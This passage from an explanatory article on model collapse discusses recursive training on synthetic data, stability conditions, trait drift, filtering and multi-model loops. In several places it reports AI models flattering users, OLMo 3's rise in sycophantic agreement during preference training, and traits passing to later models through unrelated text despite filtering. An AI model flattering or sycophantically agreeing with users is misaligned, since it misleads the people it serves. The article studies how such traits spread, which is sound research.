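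Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories became rare in its pictures, although it could still reproduce them from a photograph that contained them.

### When each model can use only part of the data

A developer with a fixed computing budget cannot keep training on a dataset that grows forever. Joshua Kazdan and his co-authors studied a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of all the data accumulated so far. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider this setup the closest match to real practice. They list the study among those in which keeping the original data put a limit on the error.

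The limit is higher than with the full pile because each random draw adds sampling noise. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average. It does this from *n* examples drawn at random from the pile, then adds *n* new ones based on its estimate. The squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's error, compared with 1.6 times if every model uses the whole pile.

### Why a small share of model text might still do harm

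Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They argue that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving no matter how much data it gets.

They also study linear regression, but here the real and synthetic answers follow two slightly different rules. Let *p* be the synthetic share of *n* examples and *c*² the average squared gap between the two rules' predictions. When there are many examples per weight,

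error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, a synthetic share of 10% leaves a floor of 0.01, which equals the first term at 100 examples per weight. A share of 1% leaves a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per weight. So a tiny synthetic share matters only to a model that is already extremely accurate. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1% as a harmful share, but the formula contains no threshold, so either figure is only an illustration.

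Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the gap *c*² fixed. In the accumulation result, the gap comes from earlier models' sampling errors, which shrink as each round's dataset grows. For loops of that kind, Dohmatob and colleagues derive a *c*² roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so the second term falls along with the first and the floor disappears. The two papers also define collapse differently. In the accumulation paper, it is error that grows without limit over the rounds, while in Dohmatob and colleagues' paper it is error that stops falling as the dataset grows.

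A trait is better described as a fixed gap between the human rule and the synthetic one, since more data would not remove a model's tendency to flatter. The formula implies that the next model moves a fraction *p* of the way from the human rule to the synthetic one, so if 10% of the data is synthetic, the model picks up a tenth of the gap. This makes it less accurate, but the trait becomes weaker, not stronger.

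Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed loops that mix in real data every round. If half the data are real, the square of the original gap falls to about 0.1% of its starting value after five rounds. However, in their simulations, training on the real half alone worked better than the loop. In a test with language models, they had GPT-2 imitate stories written by the larger model Mixtral and mixed the imitations with the originals. Moderate amounts of imitations slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The researchers expect progress to stall eventually, but that is a prediction from the theory.

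Synthetic text can help at a larger scale. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than web text, and textbook-style synthetic text alone did notably worse.

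This result contradicts the idea that any share of synthetic data does harm. It does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the real data match the test data exactly. Kang and colleagues took their human text from an unfiltered web crawl and tested on other sources, including Wikipedia, so the two did not match exactly. Their experiment also had only one round, and a different model, Mistral 7B, wrote the synthetic text. They measured loss, which does not show whether the new models picked up Mistral's habits.

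### How much human text keeps a loop stable

Quentin Bertrand and his co-authors studied loops in which every round mixes a model's outputs with human data. According to the summary of their result in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, such a loop does not collapse if the first model is close enough to the human data and the human share is large enough. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend this kind of analysis to many models, and their condition includes the single model as a special case.

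Let λ be the weight of the model-written data relative to the human data, so that λ = 1 means equal amounts. A small disturbance in one model reaches the next multiplied by no more than about

λ*M* / (α + λ(α − *L*ε)).

Here α measures how firmly the human data hold the model in place, *M* measures how strongly the model's outputs pass on a disturbance, and *L*ε accounts for the mismatch between those outputs and the human data. If the result is below 1, small disturbances die out.

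In the simplest case, a model with one adjustable weight matches the human data perfectly. Then *M* equals α, ε is zero, and the result is λ/(1 + λ), which is the model-written share of the data. If that share is half, each round halves the disturbance. If the model fits less well, so that *M* is 1.5α and *L*ε is 0.5α, the condition guarantees stability only if less than half of the data is model-written. These results ignore sampling error and apply only near a balance point.

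For a single model that learns from fair samples, that balance point is the model it would have become if trained on human text alone. If flattery rose by chance in one round, human text would pull it back to that model's level, which may not be low. When Wang and colleagues kept only centrist articles in GPT-2's training data, the human text increased the centrist share.

### Why a trait can drift while the error stays bounded

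Accumulation limits random errors because they partly cancel, but a push in the same direction every round keeps adding up. In the regression example, the variance from random errors depends on the sum of the squared batch weights, 1/*k*², which is finite. The effect of a constant push depends on the sum of the weights themselves, 1/*k*, which grows without limit. The table gives both effects as multiples of their size in the first model.

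| Number of models | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared random error, replacement | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Squared random error, accumulation | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Steady push, replacement | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Steady push, accumulation | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

Keeping earlier data while adding model outputs greatly slows the drift caused by a steady push in one direction, but doesn't stop it. Taori and Hashimoto proved that adding new human data in every round does limit the total drift. If models wrote 24% of the new examples, the total effect could never exceed about 1.3 times the error of a single round.

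Some pushes, such as sampling at a low temperature, grow along with the trait. Suppose people use one of two greetings 60% of the time, each model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, and developers sample its outputs at a temperature of 0.7. The next table shows how common that greeting becomes.

| Human text in the training data | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the start, replacement | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
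| Original text kept, accumulation | 67% | 71% | 87% |
| One fifth of every round's data | 77% | 86% | 87% |
| Half of every round's data | 65% | 66% | 66% |

When half the training text is human, the greeting settles six points above its human level. When only a fifth is human, the greeting comes close to dominating before the human text balances the sharpening. If each round's outputs are added to the existing data, the greeting keeps spreading as the human share shrinks, even though accumulation looks safe after five rounds.

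Such changes would barely affect the usual measure of error, the average loss. If a model went from using a phrase in 10% of answers to using it in 20%, while people still used it in 10%, its loss on human answers would rise by about 0.037 per answer. For a 300-token answer, that is roughly 0.0001 per token, hundreds of times smaller than the differences in the TinyStories experiment. The fourth accumulation model in that experiment had a loss of 1.75 when the outputs were sampled at temperature 0.3 and 1.74 when they were sampled at temperature 1. Three quarters of its training data came from earlier models, so either it did not learn the sharpening caused by low-temperature sampling or the loss did not show it.

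Experiments that measure a trait directly while mixing in human data are more encouraging, though they used small models. Keeping some human articles in the training data limited GPT-2's political slant in Wang and colleagues' balanced experiment. Taori and Hashimoto's dog classifier barely changed, but their model that exaggerated the link between gender and activity kept drifting. Human data seems to protect best when the model already copies proportions faithfully and so needs the least protection.

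### Whether filtering removes a trait

A developer could instead delete the outputs that visibly show a trait, as OpenAI did with creature words. Such a filter is an outside signal that reduces the trait, and it should work well for a favourite word. It works less well for a trait that can pass to the next model through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes from this effect that filtering examples by their meaning is not enough to keep harmful traits out of the next model.

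The preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' experiment survived such filtering but weakened over the rounds, so a trait that gets past a filter does not necessarily grow stronger. Their training data contained no human text, and adding some would probably have diluted the trait further.

A stricter approach is to remove everything the model wrote, whether or not it shows the trait. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) examines the limits of this approach mathematically. A generator receives a stream of valid sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An adversary may "replay" the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, by inserting them into the stream as if they were new examples.

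One defence is to ignore any sentence the generator has already produced, much as a developer might discard watermarked text. The generator could then produce so many sentences that the adversary need not show it any others, so Racca and colleagues restrict its outputs at the start. With that restriction, replay does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in a collection.

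If the number needed varies from language to language, a generator can handle some infinite collections without replay but not with it. People also sometimes write a sentence the generator has already produced, so a filter that discards every match discards some human text too. These results assume a deliberate adversary and the worst case, and they concern whether sentences are valid, not how often a trait appears. Even a developer with perfect records of a model's outputs could not always use them to separate human text from model text.

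### When several models learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so when a model is trained on its own outputs, they are usually mixed with those of other models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger tested this with two copies of Llama 3.2, each with a billion weights. They fine-tuned one on science questions, the other on school mathematics, and both on the same set of books. In each of 15 rounds, half of the training data was original and half came from the two models.

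Each model got better at the other's subject. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only 0.1. But the models also became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88. When the models trained only on the original data, the similarity fell to 0.70.

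If one model flatters users in 10% of its answers and another in 30%, and both train on an equal mixture of unselected outputs from the two, both will move towards 20%. The first model's developer would see flattery double and might blame self-training, although the rise came from the other model's outputs and the average across the two models had not changed.

Whether a model is stable can also depend on the models it exchanges outputs with. In the simplest network that fits the condition from Wei, Zhang and Zhang, two models train on human data and each other's outputs. A disturbance shrinks over a full exchange if the product of the two models' multipliers is below 1. A model with a multiplier of 1.5 isn't guaranteed to be stable on its own, but pairing it with a model whose multiplier is 0.5 gives a product of 0.75, which meets the condition. The researchers also show that exchanging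 outputs reduces the differences between models that start from different human data. They tested their theory on artificial data and small images, so applying it to language models is still an extrapolation.

### What developers disclose

Two of the most important numbers in these calculations are the share of a model's training data written by earlier models and the share written by its own predecessors. Surveys of the web cannot provide either. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that models wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora, but neither that estimate nor Visokay and colleagues' figure for the wider web identifies which models wrote the text.

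Developers have become less specific about their training data. Vu and colleagues compared what developers published about successive models and found that reports since 2023 mostly leave out the composition of the data. Meta listed the sources for the first Llama, including Wikipedia and books, but described the data for Llama 2 as "a new mix of publicly available online data". OpenAI named the datasets behind GPT-3 but not those behind GPT-4. Microsoft said that its Phi models used synthetic text, though it described the data for Phi-3 only in general terms.

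The developers of Solar Open, OLMo 2 and ChatGPT have confirmed that they reuse their own models' outputs. To estimate the drift in a particular trait, we would also need to know how they sampled and selected those outputs, and how many rounds of reuse had already taken place.

A developer could keep plenty of human text in the pretraining data and still strengthen a model's habit in the final stages of training. Models may have written much of the fine-tuning data, and the jump in OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement came during preference training, after pretraining.
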